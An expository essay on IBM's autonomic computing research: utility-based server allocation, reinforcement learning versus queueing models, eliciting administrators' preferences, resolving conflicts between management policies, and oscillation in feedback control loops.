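The learner and the queueing model performed almost identically. Both did much better than random allocation, beat the best fixed split of three servers for trading and two for batch, and came reasonably close to a calculated upper limit of about 150 points per decision. In a harder test with two trading applications and one batch job, the learner scored about 1 percent higher, which Das and colleagues did not consider significant. The learner's scores included losses from its training and random choices,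 which makes its result somewhat more impressive than a tie. The two methods usually chose the same allocation, although the queueing model tended to give trading slightly more servers.

The queueing model and the learner differed more in what they required from people. *Online Resource Allocation Using Decompositional Reinforcement Learning* (Tesauro, 2005) reports that building the queueing model took significant research effort and a detailed understanding of the system, while the learner reached the same level of performance after training overnight. A queueing model can also become less accurate if users' behavior changes gradually, while a learner may be able to keep up.

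But the learner may be slow to adapt when an administrator changes the goals. A queueing model predicts response times and a separate utility function assigns values to them, so an administrator can change the function without changing the model. This is why moving the curve in the 2004 run took effect at once. The learner's table combines the two, because each cell records how valuable a situation turned out to be under the utility function in use at the time. Das and colleagues acknowledged that the learner might have to start again from scratch after a change of utility function. Until it had relearned, the arbiter would allocate servers partly by an objective that the administrator had withdrawn.

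The learners were also not guaranteed to find the best policy. Each one observed only its own application, which kept the tables small. A single table covering two trading applications would have needed about 211,000 cells, most of which the learner would not have visited in a night. But a learner that observes only one application can miss relevant information. In Tesauro's example, a stock-trading application needs many servers while the market is open and few afterwards. If another application shares those servers but does not record the time of day, its learner cannot predict when they will become scarce and will learn the wrong values. The random allocations did little harm in the prototype, where the traffic was artificial, but Tesauro expected more complex systems to need safer ways to explore.

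### Two products with different objectives

IBM then tried to build the method into commercial products. Kephart and Das reported in 2007 that they had implemented utility functions in two of them, and that several of the difficulties arose because the products had fundamentally different types of objectives. *Towards Commercialization of Utility-based Resource Allocation* (Das, Kephart and colleagues, 2006) identifies the products as WebSphere Extended Deployment, which ran web applications, and Tivoli Intelligent Orchestrator, which moved servers between applications. WebSphere filled the role of Unity's application managers, and Tivoli filled the role of the arbiter.

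The fullest technical account is by Whalley, Tantawi and colleagues (2006), in *Experience with Collaborating Managers*. In WebSphere, an administrator sets a target response time for each class of service. A class that meets its target gets the score

(target − response time) / target

so with a target of 400 milliseconds, a response time of 300 scores 0.25. A class that misses its target gets a negative score, which an importance setting scales. WebSphere then tries to make the lowest score as high as possible. This is quite different from Unity's objective. When an application is in trouble, maximizing the lowest score draws resources toward it, whereas maximizing the total can mean abandoning it, as happened to the trading platform. The drawback is that WebSphere may spend a lot of capacity on a class that gains little from it.

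Tivoli's objective was to minimize the probability that any application would breach its service-level agreement. In a 2011 lecture, Kephart summed up the mismatch as two questions. The question for Unity's arbiter was how valuable n servers would be, while for Tivoli it was how often an application with n servers would exceed its response time goal. The obvious solution was to change Tivoli's question, but the products had different release schedules, so the team had to work in stages.

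In the version that Whalley and colleagues describe, software between WebSphere and Tivoli converted WebSphere's scores into breach probabilities. WebSphere estimated its score for the current number of servers and for up to two more or two fewer, and the converter fitted a curve through these points. The converter assigned a breach probability of 0.65 to the point where this curve crossed zero, and 0.35 to the midpoint between the first two whole numbers of servers with positive scores. It then drew an S-shaped probability curve through those two points. Tivoli normally left an application alone while its breach probability stayed between 0.35 and 0.65.

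Suppose the score crosses zero at 2.4 servers. The converter assigns a breach probability of 0.65 to 2.4 servers and 0.35 to 3.5 servers, and the curve through those points gives three servers a probability of 0.49. But WebSphere's model predicts that three servers will meet the target. The 0.49 was chosen to make Tivoli leave the allocation as it is, not to estimate how often breaches will occur. This was reasonable engineering, but an administrator who took the figure literally would have been misled. Whalley and colleagues called the two measures "incommensurate" and expected the same problem to be common wherever self-managing systems interact.

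The products also grouped machines differently. WebSphere's groups could overlap and mix different types of server, and Tivoli's could not. The team represented one WebSphere group as several Tivoli groups, and an administrator had to enter by hand which groups corresponded.

The combined system worked in tests on four servers. In one test, two servers were handling 55 simulated clients within the 400-millisecond response time target when the load rose to 60 clients and pushed the response time above the target. Tivoli recommended adding a third server 40 seconds later. A person took almost two minutes to approve the recommendation, and the server took more than four minutes to be ready, so the system recovered nearly seven minutes after the load rose. In an overnight test without human approval, the number of servers followed demand with a delay of about five minutes.

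Changing a server's job in Unity took almost no time because every server already had both applications installed. The arbiter took all three servers away from the trading platform at peak demand and returned them as soon as demand fell. If each switch had taken several minutes, this approach would have been riskier, because a commercial system would have kept customers waiting well after there was enough capacity to serve them. Walsh and colleagues listed the penalty for switching servers as an open problem in 2004, because their equations ignored it.

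Administrators also had less to specify in the products than in Unity. Instead of drawing a utility curve, they entered a target and an importance value for each class of service, and a built-in formula calculated utility from these. Whalley and colleagues still regarded deriving the targets from business goals as one of the major challenges in building self-managing systems.

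## Why administrators found utility functions hard to state

IBM had good reason to ask WebSphere administrators for only a target and an importance value. Kephart conceded in 2005 that people find utility functions "difficult and awkward to specify". Administrators weigh speed against cost and risk all the time and mostly do it well, but they struggle to write those judgments down in advance, as numbers, for situations they have not yet faced.

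### A patch every four months

Kephart's example is a rule to install the latest operating system patches every four months. Patches are corrections from the software's maker and often close security holes, so the rule sounds sensible, and it is easy to program. But a good administrator would often postpone the update because a patch may not work with other software on the machine or because the system is too busy to take down.

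The rule contains one variable, the time since the last update. Each reason to postpone an update adds another variable, and the exceptions soon need their own exceptions. If the administrator adds "unless the server is overloaded", a server that is always overloaded never gets its patches. The autonomic manager may also be unable to observe what matters. It can easily measure load, but it can't detect whether an untested patch will break the payroll program.

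A utility function ought to handle this better, because it lets the system weigh reasons against each other. Suppose an update takes the server down for an hour, which would cost the company $20,000 this month, its busiest, or $2,000 next month, and that waiting carries a 1 percent chance of a break-in through the unpatched hole. If a break-in would cost $500,000, waiting costs $5,000 in expected losses plus $2,000 for the downtime, so the administrator should wait. If a break-in would cost more than $1.8 million, the administrator should update now. An experienced administrator can make this decision without putting a price on a break-in, but a utility function needs that price, and few administrators have had reason to work it out.

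The number of judgments also grows quickly. Five attributes with three levels each make 243 combinations. A common shortcut is to value each level of each attribute separately and add up the results, which takes only 15 numbers. But this assumes that the value of one attribute doesn't depend on the others, which is false for patches. A month's delay matters little on a machine with no internet connection but a great deal on one that takes customers' payments.

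IBM's own researchers had similar trouble in their project to save cooling energy, where a single sensor over the limit at first scored as badly as ten. Kephart noted that finding out a person's preferences was "not trivial", and the team tried several kinds of function. In one, the administrator sets a maximum temperature, and the best fan settings depended heavily on that maximum. With a limit below 76 degrees Fahrenheit, the best setting ran the fans of both cooling units at 60 percent, while with a higher limit it turned one unit's fan off. Industry guidelines also specify a minimum temperature, so the team drew a version of the curve with both limits.

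Another version measured both heat and energy in dollars per year, counting heat as the cost of the equipment it wears out. An administrator would have had to know how much heat shortens a machine's life, and the published figures varied so widely that any answer would have been a guess. The lecture says a rise of 35 degrees Celsius cuts the lifetime of Seagate drives to a quarter, while Google reported little deterioration below 40 degrees.

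### Seven levels of importance

Kephart listed three ways to obtain a utility function: from a service-level agreement, by elicitation, or from a simple template. An agreement is the easiest source when one exists. WebSphere used a template, a built-in formula with a few blanks for the administrator to fill in.

*Operational policies*, a page of IBM's documentation, defines a service policy as a performance goal and, in some cases, an importance level. The administrator sets both. The goal can be an average response time or a percentile, and *Service policies, work classes, and routing policies* gives the example of answering 95 percent of requests in under 1,000 milliseconds. The same performance can meet one kind of goal and miss the other. If 90 requests take 200 milliseconds each and ten take 2,200, the average is 400. That meets a 400-millisecond average goal, even though one customer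 in ten waits more than two seconds, but it misses the percentile goal because only 90 percent of requests are answered in under 1,000 milliseconds.

Importance has seven levels: Lowest, Lower, Low, Medium, High, Higher and Highest. WebSphere uses them when a long and intense overload makes it impossible to meet every goal. The documentation warns that rating all work as highest can create a bottleneck. Customers might do it anyway, since anyone responsible for an application has a reason to call it important, but the levels only help if some applications get low ones.

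The template saves a lot of work and prevents some mistakes. Administrators don't draw a curve, so they can't accidentally make one as steep as the one that caused Unity's trading platform to lose all its servers. But they also can't specify how much more important High is than Medium, or that a slow answer is still much better than none, because IBM's formula is the same for every customer.

Importance is also hard to set correctly because it has little effect until the system is overloaded. An administrator who picks the wrong level may see nothing wrong for months, much like the one who wrote 30 cents instead of 40 for silver customers. *Define a service policy*, from the documentation of a later version, advises that choosing the level takes some planning. It also describes an option to have the product monitor for persistent violations of a policy and create a task when one occurs. The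 task gives someone a chance to reconsider the goal, but monitoring detects only missed goals, and the system may meet a badly chosen goal every day.

### Choosing the next question

Elicitation can capture more detail than a template, but a full utility function might take thousands of questions. Researchers therefore looked for ways to make good decisions after only a few. *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* (Boutilier, Das and colleagues, 2003) applied this idea to the negotiation between a resource arbiter and its application managers. In Unity, each manager sent the arbiter a value for every possible number of servers. In a larger system, calculating even one such value might take a lot of optimization and simulation, so the paper's method had the arbiter request values for a few well-chosen allocations and decide on incomplete information.

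Suppose an arbiter has six servers for an online shop and a reporting job, and is considering only two ways to divide them. The managers have reported that the shop is worth 40 with two servers and 100 with six, and that reporting is worth 50 with two and 70 with six. Nobody has calculated the values for four servers, but if extra servers never lower a value, as Boutilier and colleagues also assume, the shop's must be between 40 and 100 and reporting's between 50 and 70.

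| Servers, shop/reporting | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/2 | 90 | 150 | 20 |
| 2/4 | 90 | 110 | 60 |

Regret is the value lost by choosing one allocation when another would have been better. Giving the shop four servers leads to the most regret if the unknown values turn out to be 40 for the shop and 70 for reporting. That allocation then yields 90 and the alternative 110, so the regret is 20. The alternative leads to the most regret if the shop's value is 100 and reporting's is 50. It then yields 90 instead of 150, so the regret is 60. Minimax regret selects the allocation with the smallest maximum regret, so the shop gets four servers. Comparing worst cases alone would not have settled the choice, because either allocation could yield as little as 90.

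In general, let V(a, u) be the total value of allocation a under a set of utility functions u, one for each manager, and let U contain every such set that is consistent with the answers so far. Then

MR(a, a′) = max over u in U of [V(a′, u) − V(a, u)]

MR(a) = max over a′ of MR(a, a′)

and the arbiter chooses the a with the lowest MR(a). The method does not require probabilities. Boutilier and colleagues chose it for that reason, since they had no good way to estimate how likely one utility function was compared with another.

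If a possible loss of 20 is too much, the arbiter can ask another question, but it should pick one whose answer could change the decision. Asking for reporting's value with four servers cannot, because whatever the answer, the regret of 4/2 is at most 20 and the regret of 2/4 is at least 40. The arbiter should instead ask for the shop's value with four servers. If the answer is 75, then 4/2 yields 125, more than 2/4 can reach, and the regret is zero. If the answer is 45, then 4/2 yields only 95, and the arbiter should switch to 2/4, which can now lose at most 5.

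Boutilier and colleagues turned this into a procedure. In each round, the arbiter finds an allocation with approximately the lowest maximum regret and the adversary's best alternative. For each manager, these two allocations fall into intervals between amounts whose values are already known. The arbiter picks the interval with more uncertainty, based on its width and the difference in value between its ends, and queries the value at its midpoint. It then recalculates and either accepts the allocation or makes another query.

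They tested the procedure in a simulated data center with three or four application managers, each serving two classes of customers. The contracts paid well for response times under a threshold and almost nothing above it. They compared the procedure with two alternatives, asking questions at random and halving every interval. In the published runs, minimax regret fell roughly exponentially with the number of questions under their procedure, and much more slowly under the other two. It fell more slowly with four managers than with three, because there was more to find out. With more than four managers, the computation became impractical beyond about 15 questions each.

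Boutilier and colleagues proved that in the worst case no finite number of questions brings minimax regret below half of the largest manager's full value. This can happen when a manager's utility is close to a step, jumping from zero to its full value at some unknown number of servers, because the arbiter can keep asking without finding out which side of the jump an allocation falls on. The halving method reaches that level within 2n(n − 1) questions per manager, or 12 for three managers and 24 for four. Steep utility functions were common in this field. The simulated contracts were slightly smoothed steps, as was Unity's trading curve, although regret still fell quickly in the simulation.

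These results are good evidence that an arbiter can decide well with little information, but much weaker evidence that an administrator could supply that information. The arbiter queried application managers, which are software that calculates answers from a contract and a performance model and gives the same answer every time. The hard part is writing the contracts, which a person had already done before the experiment began.

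Patrascu, Boutilier and colleagues (2005), in *New Approaches to Optimization and Utility Elicitation in Autonomic Computing*, addressed the heavy computation with a much faster algorithm for minimizing regret. They also introduced new rules for choosing questions, which found near-optimal allocations with very little utility information. They compared how much utility information these rules and Nelder-Mead needed. Nelder-Mead is a general search method that evaluates a function at a few points and moves toward the better ones. It takes less computation because it does not calculate regret. Here too, the utility information came from the computing elements.

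*Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) describes a related method, designed for people, that uses standard gambles, a technique from decision theory. An administrator might have to choose between a guaranteed response time of 200 milliseconds and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of 50 milliseconds and a 30 percent chance of no service at all. If 50 milliseconds has a utility of 1 and no service has a utility of 0, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.7, so an administrator who prefers the guaranteed 200 milliseconds values it at 0.7 or more. Each answer narrows the range of possible utilities, and the method picks gambles that should reduce minimax regret in as few questions as possible.

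The mathematics carries over well from programs to people, but it is odd to ask administrators to weigh a 30 percent chance of no service when their job is to prevent it. Kephart suggested adapting elicitation techniques from electronic commerce. However, shoppers usually choose among products they can picture, while administrators would have to judge combinations of speed, cost and risk that may never have occurred together.

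### Watching administrators at work

While these methods were under development, another IBM group studied how administrators made decisions. *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* (Barrett, Maglio and colleagues, 2004) describes the group's visits to large US service centers that ran databases and websites for customers. Two researchers went on each visit, which lasted three to five days, and usually followed one administrator a day. The group collected nearly 200 hours of video.

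The administrators spent much of their time rehearsing. They could spend a week preparing to run a handful of commands, because the systems that served customers could go down only during short maintenance windows. They typically tested changes on several levels of practice machines, ending with an exact copy of the live system. In one rehearsal, Christine, a database administrator, accidentally deleted a semicolon while editing a script. The script failed partway through, and she and a colleague concluded that it had created a faulty table. They spent a long time trying to delete the table before realizing that it did not exist, and restoring the system to its starting point took over an hour.

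Christine got error messages, but an administrator who writes a valid policy that means something other than intended gets none. Barrett and colleagues expected high-level policies to add such misunderstandings to the familiar typing mistakes, and to spread the consequences over more machines. They therefore argued that even a self-configuring system needs to have its "goals tested". They recommended realistic test systems, an easy way to undo changes, and a gradual start in which the system only recommends actions until administrators are comfortable with its advice. Starting with recommendations adds delay, as the wait for approval in the WebSphere and Tivoli test showed.

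The administrators also worked without a full picture of their systems. One told the researchers that if running the system required understanding all of it, "we are lost". Much of what they needed to know was not in the machines they managed. One administrator took a long time to trace a fault because the customer had changed a product at its own site without the administrator's knowledge. Another had to find the person who controlled access to a web server and persuade her to grant permission before repairing it. In three troubleshooting episodes that Barrett and colleagues analyzed, such diversions took about a quarter of the time. *Studying Reactive, Risky, Complex, Long-Spanning, and Collaborative Work* (Kandogan, Haber and colleagues, 2009) later described the work as sometimes reactive and sometimes carefully planned, but always complex and collaborative.

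A policy that one person writes in advance may miss the reason to postpone a patch, which could be something a colleague mentions that morning. Kephart took this example from field studies of administrators, which Paul Maglio led, and concluded that writing policy would be much more iterative than many people had imagined. The evidence is indirect, since the administrators were running conventional systems and nobody had asked them for a utility function. Kephart also described the work as preliminary.

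### Poor tools or unfinished preferences

One explanation is that administrators had clear preferences but lacked decent tools for stating them. Kephart called for interfaces that would let people state goals naturally and see their likely effects, with enough structure to keep mistakes rare. The field studies support part of this. *Design Guidelines for System Administration Tools Developed through Ethnographic Field Studies*, by Haber and Bailey, bases its advice to toolmakers on four years of such visits, and a tool that checked scripts for missing semicolons would have saved Christine a lot of trouble. A better interface could also ask what to do about overloaded servers before it accepted a patching rule, since the administrator already has that preference and only needs reminding.

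The other explanation is that people form some of their preferences only when a situation requires them. An administrator who has never had to put a price on a break-in has no figure in mind to elicit, and will probably make one up if asked. Elicitation by minimax regret assumes that a true utility function exists, that it belongs to the set U, and that it does not change between questions. Suppose the shop's owner decides in December that gift orders matter most. The answers from June are then out of date, and bounds derived from them may exclude the owner's actual preferences. Questions about response times, however many, will also not reveal a concern about software compatibility.

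The original utility function in IBM's cooling project overlooked a preference that administrators already held, since most would have said at once that one hot sensor is better than ten. But they could hardly have had a settled view of how much equipment life to give up for lower energy bills when the published figures disagreed so widely.

A direct test would be to give administrators an excellent interface, run the system for several months, and record how often and why they changed their utility functions. None of these studies did that. Based on the evidence, I think better interfaces would have prevented many errors but left much of the patching problem in place, because the reasons for postponing an update arise one at a time and often outside the system.

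If so, policies need regular revision, and someone has to notice when it is due. Barrett and colleagues warned that automation makes people less likely to notice. Operators who trust a system watch it less closely, and designers tend to hide details that seem to have become irrelevant. An administrator who schedules every update by hand keeps finding reasons to postpone one, but an administrator who wrote the four-month rule two years ago may learn of such a reason only when the payroll program stops working.

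## Conflicts between goals

Policies that are sensible individually can still conflict. Large systems usually have several administrators, who write policies at different times and for different purposes. Their rules may contradict each other, as when one policy lets an accounts supervisor sign payment checks and another forbids it. A system may also be able to meet its response-time goal for gold customers or for silver customers in the busy hour, but not both. Or its autonomic managers may optimize for measures that can't be compared, such as WebSphere's scores and Tivoli's breach probabilities. Managers with compatible goals can also disturb each other, but that is a control problem.

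### Contradictory rules

Researchers in network management studied contradictory rules well before IBM launched its program. In *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management*, Moffett and Sloman (1994) distinguished policies that permit or forbid an action from policies that require or deter it. Each policy has subjects, who carry out the action, and targets, the objects they act on.

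Two policies can conflict only if they have at least one subject or target in common. If their subjects, targets and actions all overlap, a program can often detect a conflict without knowing what the action means. For example, it can tell that "X may do A to Y" contradicts "X must not do A to Y". Moffett and Sloman considered this contradiction very serious because an automated system has no way to decide whether to allow the action. They worried less about cases where one policy requires the supervisor to sign checks and another forbids it. The outcome is clear because the system will block the signature, although the company's payments may stop.

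*Conflict analysis for management policies* (Lupu and Sloman, 1997) described a tool for this analysis. Lupu and Sloman published a fuller classification in 1999, which *A Survey of Policy Specification Approaches* (Damianou, Bandara and colleagues, 2002) summarizes. One category in the classification is the unauthorized obligation, an instruction to do something the subject has no authority to do. In a system that forbids everything by default, an administrator can create one just by forgetting to write the matching permission.

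Other conflicts depend on what the actions mean. To guard against fraud, many companies don't let the same person enter a payment and sign the check for it. If two permissions together let one supervisor do both, a program that only compares their wording won't detect the conflict, since neither forbids anything. Moffett and Sloman proposed a table of conflicting pairs of actions, which people who know the business would have to fill in. Aphale, Norman and Şensoy, in *Goal Directed Conflict Resolution and Policy Refinement*, give a hospital example in which nurses may perform tests on patients but must not update health records. Performing a test updates the record, so a program can find the conflict only if it has a model of what each action does.

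Some conflicts appear only at run time. Suppose one rule requires restarting any server that has run for 30 days, and another forbids restarting a server during a customer's payment. The rules conflict only when a server reaches its thirtieth day during a payment. Damianou and colleagues point out that finding such conflicts in advance means analyzing the system in every possible state. Craven, Lobo and colleagues later combined a formal policy language with a model of how the system behaves in *A Formal Framework for Policy Analysis*.

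### Which rule wins

Lupu and Sloman argued that preventing all overlaps was neither possible nor desirable, and that many overlaps were harmless. Their tool used precedence rules to settle some conflicts automatically, which left fewer for people to resolve.

One common rule for resolving conflicts is that prohibitions take precedence. Damianou and colleagues explain this as "do no harm", on the assumption that blocking an action is safer than allowing it. The assumption fails if the blocked action is shutting down an overheating server. Another common rule is that the more specific policy takes precedence.

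*Flexible Resolution of Authorisation Conflicts in Distributed Systems* (Dong, Russello and Dulay, 2008) describes a university department with one policy that bars students from the color printers and another that lets PhD students use them. If prohibitions take precedence, PhD students can't print in color, and the exception written for them has no effect. If the more specific policy takes precedence, they can, which is clearly what the department wanted.

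But suppose the color toner is running out, and an administrator bars all students from the color printers for a week. The more specific permission still takes precedence, so PhD students can keep printing. According to *Precedence*, a slide from Imperial College London, administrators need prohibitions to override permissions when they revoke access rights. The two policies are worded as before and only the administrator's intention has changed, so a precedence rule based only on wording must give the wrong result in one of the cases.

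Dong and colleagues let administrators choose precedence rules for each part of a system. The software in their example also lets an administrator mark a general policy as final, so it overrides more specific ones. This would solve the toner problem if the administrator remembers that exceptions exist.

A precedence rule can also hide a mistake in a policy. In another of Aphale and colleagues' examples, doctors must not modify a patient's chemotherapy, but oncology specialists may. If prohibitions take precedence, the hospital stops the doctors who are qualified to modify it. Aphale and colleagues traced the conflict to a badly worded prohibition, which should have applied to general practitioners. If the more specific policy took precedence, oncologists could modify the treatment, as they should, but nobody would learn that the prohibition needed correcting.

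Administrators can instead give every policy a numerical priority. Damianou and colleagues warn that this easily leads to inconsistent behavior when several people assign the numbers, as is common in distributed systems. For example, one administrator may give a policy an 8 while another gives an equally important policy a 5.

### Queries and a backup

Kephart's 2005 paper describes a database that has to serve a given number of queries a minute and run a full backup every 24 hours. An optimizer in its manager calculates that queries need 25 percent more bandwidth and 10 percent more memory. A planner in the same manager calculates that the backup must start immediately and run at high priority until it finishes. Kephart observed that it is hard to tell whether these plans conflict, because they use different terms and may have been made at different times.

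Suppose, considering only bandwidth, that the disk can move 200 megabytes a second. Queries are using 100 of these, and the optimizer is trying to raise that to 125 to meet the target of 1,000 queries a minute. The backup has to copy 1,440 gigabytes in the four hours before its deadline, which takes 100 megabytes a second. Together, the queries and the backup need 225 megabytes a second, so no setting satisfies both goals.

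Neither plan shows this, because the optimizer's omits the backup's size and deadline and the planner's omits bandwidth. "High priority" only means that the backup goes ahead of other work. Each plan also passes when checked on its own. The planner's was correct when the planner made it, because queries were then using 100 megabytes a second and the other 100 were free.

If the backup were only 1,080 gigabytes, the goals would be compatible, since 75 and 125 megabytes a second add up to exactly 200. The plans could still conflict. If a high-priority backup reads as fast as it can, say 150 megabytes a second, queries get only 50 for two hours. The manager should slow the backup down so that the system can meet both goals. To work this out, it has to convert both plans into megabytes a second, using the size of the backup, its deadline and the capacity of the disk.

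Sometimes no conversion is possible. Moffett and Sloman describe a computer that appears as two separate objects, one in a maintenance application and one in a scheduling application. Maintenance takes the computer out of service while the scheduler needs it running, and the software has no record that the two objects represent the same machine. They concluded that only the system's designers could prevent this. In *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance* (2002), Myers and Morley studied software agents that controlled trucks and helicopters in simulated disaster relief. Contradictory instructions were easy to detect, but plans that would later compete for the same resource were generally hard to detect, and Myers and Morley left that problem to others.

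### Priorities, constraints and weights

Once the manager has found that the database needs 225 megabytes a second and has 200, it needs some method of dividing them. Strict priority satisfies one goal in full and gives the other what is left. A hard constraint is a limit that every acceptable plan must respect. A weighted sum scores how far the system achieves each goal, multiplies each score by a weight and looks for the highest total. If q is the bandwidth for queries, b the bandwidth for the backup and w the weight on queries, one such sum is

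U = w × q/125 + b/100

where q + b = 200, q is at most 125 and b is at most 100. The first fraction is the share of the query target that the database meets, and the second is the share of the backup that is complete at the deadline.

| Method | Queries (MB/s) | Backup (MB/s) | Queries per minute | Backup complete at deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority, queries first | 125 | 75 | 1,000 | 75% |
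| Strict priority, backup first | 100 | 100 | 800 | 100% |
| Both goals as hard constraints | None | None | No solution | No solution |
| At least 900 queries, then as much backup as possible | 112.5 | 87.5 | 900 | 88% |
| Weighted sum, w = 1 | 100 | 100 | 800 | 100% |
| Weighted sum, w = 1.3 | 125 | 75 | 1,000 | 75% |
| Smallest sum of squared shortfalls | 110 | 90 | 880 | 90% |

Strict priority only requires an administrator to rank the goals, but it would delay the backup by hours to serve one more query. It suits cases where one goal always outranks another, such as the US defense rules that Moffett and Sloman cite, under which mandatory security restrictions always override permissions that individuals grant. Making both goals hard constraints yields no plan, but it shows the administrator that the goals conflict. Relaxing one of them to 900 queries produces a compromise, but someone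 has to choose that number.

The weighted sum in effect gives one goal strict priority over the other. Each megabyte a second that moves from the backup to queries changes the total by the same amount, so the best plan moves either as much as queries can use or nothing. It puts queries first if w is above 1.25 and the backup first if w is below 1.25. To get a compromise, the administrator needs a formula in which large shortfalls count disproportionately, such as the sum of squares in the last row. The weighted sum also treats a backup that is 75 percent complete as worth three quarters of a full one, although a partial backup may be useless for restoring the database.

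A system for managing internet telephone calls had the same all-or-nothing property. Turner and Campbell (2009), in *Goals and Conflicts in Telephony*, treated goal refinement, the process of turning goals into rules a system can carry out, as an optimization problem. Most other researchers used logic to derive the rules in advance. In Turner and Campbell's system, each goal maximizes or minimizes a measure, such as network use or call cost, and an expert writes a library of rules and states the effects of each. When a call arrives, the system tries every permissible combination of the rules that apply and picks the one with the highest score. In their example, the score is

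0.03BQ + 0.0008BT + 6H − rT − 0.02RT

where B is bandwidth, Q is quality, T is the time limit in seconds, H and R are the numbers of calls handled and received, and r is the cost in cents per second.

The example is a long-distance call about a contract. The best rules add a lawyer and video, which raises B to 640, and set a time limit. With Q at 8, H and R at 5 and r at 0.1, a ten-minute limit scores 371 and a one-minute limit scores 202, so the system allows ten minutes. When the cost rises above about 0.41 cents a second, the one-minute limit scores higher, and the system disconnects the lawyer and the client after a minute. The library also contains a five-minute limit, but the score is linear in T, so that limit can never score higher than both of the others.

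Turner and Campbell tested how much their weights mattered. The same rules remained best over a wide range of values, with changes only in the time limit. For example, the weight on bandwidth use could vary from about 0.35 to 10 without any effect. They concluded that their choices were defensible. This is good evidence that a small error in a weight would have done little harm in their sample call, but it doesn't show that a company would want the results. The four goals also left out confidentiality. A separate rule dealt with the risk that video would reveal something private to an outsider by adding a manager to the call to monitor the picture.

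### A common language of value

Turner and Campbell could put all their goals into one formula because one system controlled the calls. In a data center, each product had its own criteria, and Kephart wrote that these were often so incompatible that nobody could coherently state a goal for the whole system. Some products offered few ways to set goals and relied on assumptions their makers had built in. Kephart proposed utility as a common language, which Unity's managers already used with their arbiter.

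In the database example, the common unit could be dollars. Putting the backup first loses 200 queries a minute for four hours, or 48,000 queries. If each query earns a cent, that costs $480. Putting queries first makes the backup 80 minutes late. If the chance of losing the day's data in that time is 1 in 10,000 and the loss would cost $1 million, the expected cost is $100, so queries should come first. If the loss would cost $10 million, the expected cost rises to $1,000, and the backup should come first.

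This improves on a weight of 1.3, which nobody can check, because people can investigate what a query earns and how often disks fail. But the manager still needs a common unit for resources, such as megabytes a second, to detect that the two plans conflict. Someone also has to put a price on lost data, and Myers and Morley called functions that combine such different values "notoriously difficult to define".

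### Whose goals count

A single scale can also hide a dispute between people. Suppose the sales director, whose department earns money from queries, puts the cost of losing a day's data at $1 million, and the auditor puts it at $10 million. An administrator enters $4 million, so the system puts queries ahead of the backup. The average of the two estimates, $5.5 million, would have put the backup first. The system keeps no record that the two disagreed.

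Adding up scores can also favor whoever writes the most rules. Myers and Morley's agents ranked each plan by adding the priorities of the instructions it satisfied and subtracting the priorities of those it violated. One instruction with priority 5 therefore loses to three with priority 2, even if the three express a single wish in different words. Moffett and Sloman mention a book on policy that discusses conflicts entirely as power struggles between opposing parties, but their own model did not cover such struggles.

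A defender of the common scale can reply that the dispute exists under every method. Under strict priority, someone still has to decide which goal comes first, and it is even harder to see the reasons behind an order of goals. With a dollar figure, the auditor has something definite to challenge and can also see when a disagreement doesn't matter, since every estimate below $4.8 million leads to the same decision. Kephart expected managers within one organization to be largely cooperative, and thought economic incentives would become very important only when systems crossed organizational boundaries.

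The reply is convincing about the choice of method, but Kephart seems too optimistic about organizations. Departments of the same company compete for servers, and each has a reason to exaggerate what its work is worth. A modest safeguard would be to store each party's estimate under its own name and ask a person to decide when the estimates lead to different actions. Myers and Morley suggested something similar, using written policies for the clear cases and leaving the rest to a human supervisor. They preferred this to referring every conflict to the supervisor, who might then face too many decisions.

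## Oscillation in feedback loops and between managers

An autonomic manager with a single clear goal can still miss it, because each correction may overshoot the target and require another in the opposite direction. This oscillation comes from the control itself, not from outside changes. It can also arise between two managers that work well separately.

### One loop, with and without delay

Take a manager that tries to keep a server's processor 50 percent busy. At each step it measures the error, which is the reading minus the target, and makes a correction meant to remove a fraction K of it. If the correction takes full effect before the next reading, then

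e(k+1) = e(k) − K·e(k) = (1 − K)·e(k)

where e(k) is the error at step k. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − K. With K at 0.5 the error halves every time, and with K at 1 it disappears at once. If K is between 1 and 2, the manager overshoots, but by less each time. Above 2 it overshoots by more each time. The loop therefore settles for any K between 0 and 2.

Now let the manager act on readings that are one step old:

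e(k+1) = e(k) − K·e(k−1)

Whether this loop settles depends on the solutions in which every step multiplies the error by the same number z. These satisfy z² − z + K = 0. For K above 0.25, the two solutions for z are complex numbers of size √K, so the error swings around zero. The swings shrink only if K is below 1, which is half the limit without the one-step delay. At K = 1, an error of 10 points runs through 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and then repeats forever.

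The table starts with a processor that has just jumped from 50 to 60 percent busy.

| Step | K = 1.2, no delay | K = 1.2, one step of delay | K = 0.25, one step of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 48.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 50.4 | 48.0 | 57.5 |
| 3 | 49.9 | 36.0 | 55.0 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 38.4 | 53.1 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 55.2 | 51.9 |
| 6 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 51.1 |
| 7 | 50.0 | 62.9 | 50.6 |
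| 8 | 50.0 | 39.9 | 50.4 |
| 9 | 50.0 | 24.5 | 50.2 |

A K of 1.2 works very well when there is no delay. With delay, the processor is already below the target at step 2, but the manager is still responding to the reading of 60 from step 1, so it takes off another 12 points. From then on, every correction comes too late, and the swings grow until they reach the processor's limits.

*A Control Theory Foundation for Self-Managing Computing Systems* (Diao, Hellerstein and colleagues, 2005) shows this oscillation on an Apache web server. The server ran without control for 300 seconds. Then the team switched on a badly designed controller with a target of 50 percent, and processor use began to swing more and more widely because the controller overreacted to random variation in the readings.

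A smaller K stops the oscillation, as the last column shows, but the server then takes several steps to get near its target, and the workload may have changed by then. Waiting for earlier corrections to take effect has the same drawback. In the test of WebSphere and Tivoli, a new server took more than four minutes to be ready. A manager that ordered another every 40 seconds until response times recovered would have ordered about seven before the first could help.

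The swings themselves can also reduce performance. *Introduction to Control Theory And Its Application to Computing Systems* (Abdelzaher, Diao and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a database that keeps resizing the areas of memory where it holds copies of data from disk. Each change forces it to write old pages to disk and read new ones, which slows the queries that the resizing was meant to speed up.

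### What feedback control needs from a goal

Hellerstein, Diao and colleagues (2004) wrote the textbook *Feedback Control of Computing Systems* because designers often automated systems ad hoc and got wild oscillations or very slow responses. Feedback control works only if the goal has a target that the system can measure and the designer knows how the measurement responds to each adjustment.

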